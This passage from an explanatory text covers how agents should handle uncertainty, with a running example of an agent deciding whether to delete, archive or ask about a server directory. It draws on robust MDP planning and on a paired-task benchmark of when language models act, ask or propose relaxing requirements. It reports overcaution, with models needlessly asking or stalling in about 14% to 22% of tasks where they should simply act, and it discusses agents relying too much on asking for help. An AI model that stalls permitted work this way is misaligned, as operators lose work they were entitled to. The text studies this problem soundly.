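Abate and colleagues tested the new method on agents that have to cross a slippery grid in as few steps as possible. Each move comes in two versions. One has a fixed chance of slipping, and the other has a chance that is no higher and may be lower. PRISM, a popular program for analysing Markov decision processes, chose the better version in 21% to 90% of the states, depending largely on which version came first in its input. The new method chose it in every state. It took about 11% longer than PRISM on grids with 10,000 states and about twice as long on the smallest grids. Abate and colleagues don't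 report how many steps the better choices saved.

The agent on the server faces a similar tie between archiving and asking at a horizon of 3. Info-gap theory favours asking, which is also safe beyond that horizon. A best-effort agent archives the directory, because archiving is never worse within the horizon and is usually better. The right choice depends on whether the designer trusts the horizon as a limit on the error. If so, a best-effort policy gives up nothing in the worst case. But the best-effort method applies only to exact ties. At a horizon of 3.1, asking has a slightly better guarantee, so the agent asks, no matter how much better archiving would usually be. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies whose worst cases are nearly as good.

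### Asking only when the answer matters

An agent may also be uncertain about what people want. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether language models can tell when this uncertainty should stop them from acting. They use three rules:

- **Act** if one action is acceptable under every preference or objective that the request allows.
- **Ask** if each possibility has an acceptable action but no action is acceptable under all of them.
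- **Relax** if no action meets the requirements, by proposing the cheapest permitted change to them and an action that would then work.

Suppose the operator has not said whether freeing space matters more than keeping files easy to restore. If archiving is best either way, the agent should archive the directory without asking. If deleting is best under one priority and archiving under the other, it should ask which priority applies. If the operator wants 500 gigabytes freed but lets the agent touch only 300 gigabytes of files, asking about priorities won't help, so the agent should propose a smaller target or ask for access to more files.

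Li and colleagues wrote 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people. They arranged the tasks in pairs. Both tasks in a pair have the same source of uncertainty, but the model should act in one and ask or propose a change in the other. An exact solver determined the right decisions.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks and got both members right in 85.6% of pairs. Of its 321 mistakes, 303 were in the half of the tasks where it should simply have acted. It unnecessarily asked or proposed a change in about 14% of those tasks, but made the wrong decision in fewer than 1% of the tasks where it needed to ask or propose a change. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the same tendency, with error rates of about 22% and 4%.

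Li and colleagues gave three models the same 2,160 tasks with different instructions on how to answer, and the form of the answer had a surprisingly large effect. The table shows how often the decision was right and, in brackets, how often the response also contained a usable action, question or proposal.

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 93% (51%) | 86% (32%) | 92% (51%) |
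| **Exact content and format** | 95% (94%) | 91% (87%) | 96% (96%) |
| **Exact content and format, plus evidence** | 98% (97%) | 94% (92%) | 97% (97%) |

The evidence could be the best action under each possible preference. The model's decisions improved when it had to write this out, which is similar to filling in the server table before choosing. An operator could use this finding immediately. Reminding the model to consider intervening made little difference once the instructions were clear.

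The low figures in brackets for the original instructions are partly due to how Li and colleagues checked the responses. In the larger set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra recognised all 720 impossible requests, but none of its responses passed because they lacked an action in the field that the program checked. The instructions had not consistently explained what belonged in that field.

The benchmark tests uncertainty about preferences, objectives and requirements but not about the environment. The models had exact information about what each action would do, and the preference tasks involved only two possible rankings. If the agent on the server applied the same rule to states and accepted only the best action in each, it would always ask, because each of the three states has a different best action. If it accepted any payoff of at least 2, it could archive the directory without asking. The rule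 therefore needs a standard for what is acceptable, as robust satisficing does.

Li and colleagues tested existing models and did not train any to follow their rules, so their results don't show whether training could prevent needless questions without making the model skip necessary ones.

### From small tasks to deployed agents

A deployed agent could use disagreement as a warning, but probably not with 2,000 networks, because training even a few separate large language models is expensive. Asking one model the same question several times is cheaper, but its answers may all contain the same mistake.

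Disagreement between networks also fails to reveal a change that looks familiar. The letters that Mohammedalamen and colleagues' most cautious agent labelled without asking for help usually resembled digits, such as *o* for 0 or *s* for 5. The same problem arises on the server where another team has just started storing records in the usual directory, and a mistake there could do much more harm. Adding more networks would not help if they all agreed because the new situation resembled a familiar one.

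The safe options in these experiments were also safer than real ones. Asking for help always earned 0.25 or came with a clear signal that it was unavailable, the arm with the lower reward never had a trap, and Ebtekar and Cohen's mentor can take over at once. On a server, the owner may be on leave and the archive may be faulty. An agent trained where help always works could learn to rely on it too much. Its training should therefore include cases where the safe option fails and the agent can find out only by checking.

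The figures for lost reward depend even more on the task. Caution lost almost no reward on familiar digits, but it gave up nearly all the available gain in a safe world with two arms. An operator can't use either figure to predict how many needless questions an agent will ask on a real server. Both results suggest measuring lost reward separately for familiar situations, unfamiliar but harmless ones, and unfamiliar and dangerous ones, because an average over all three would depend mainly on how many of each the test contained.

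The paired tasks of Li and colleagues would be useful for this. An operator could make two copies of an unfamiliar server that differ only in whether a working backup of the directory exists, and let the agent find out whether there is one. The agent should delete the directory if there is a backup, and otherwise archive it or ask. An agent that always asks would be right on half the servers but would not get any pair right.
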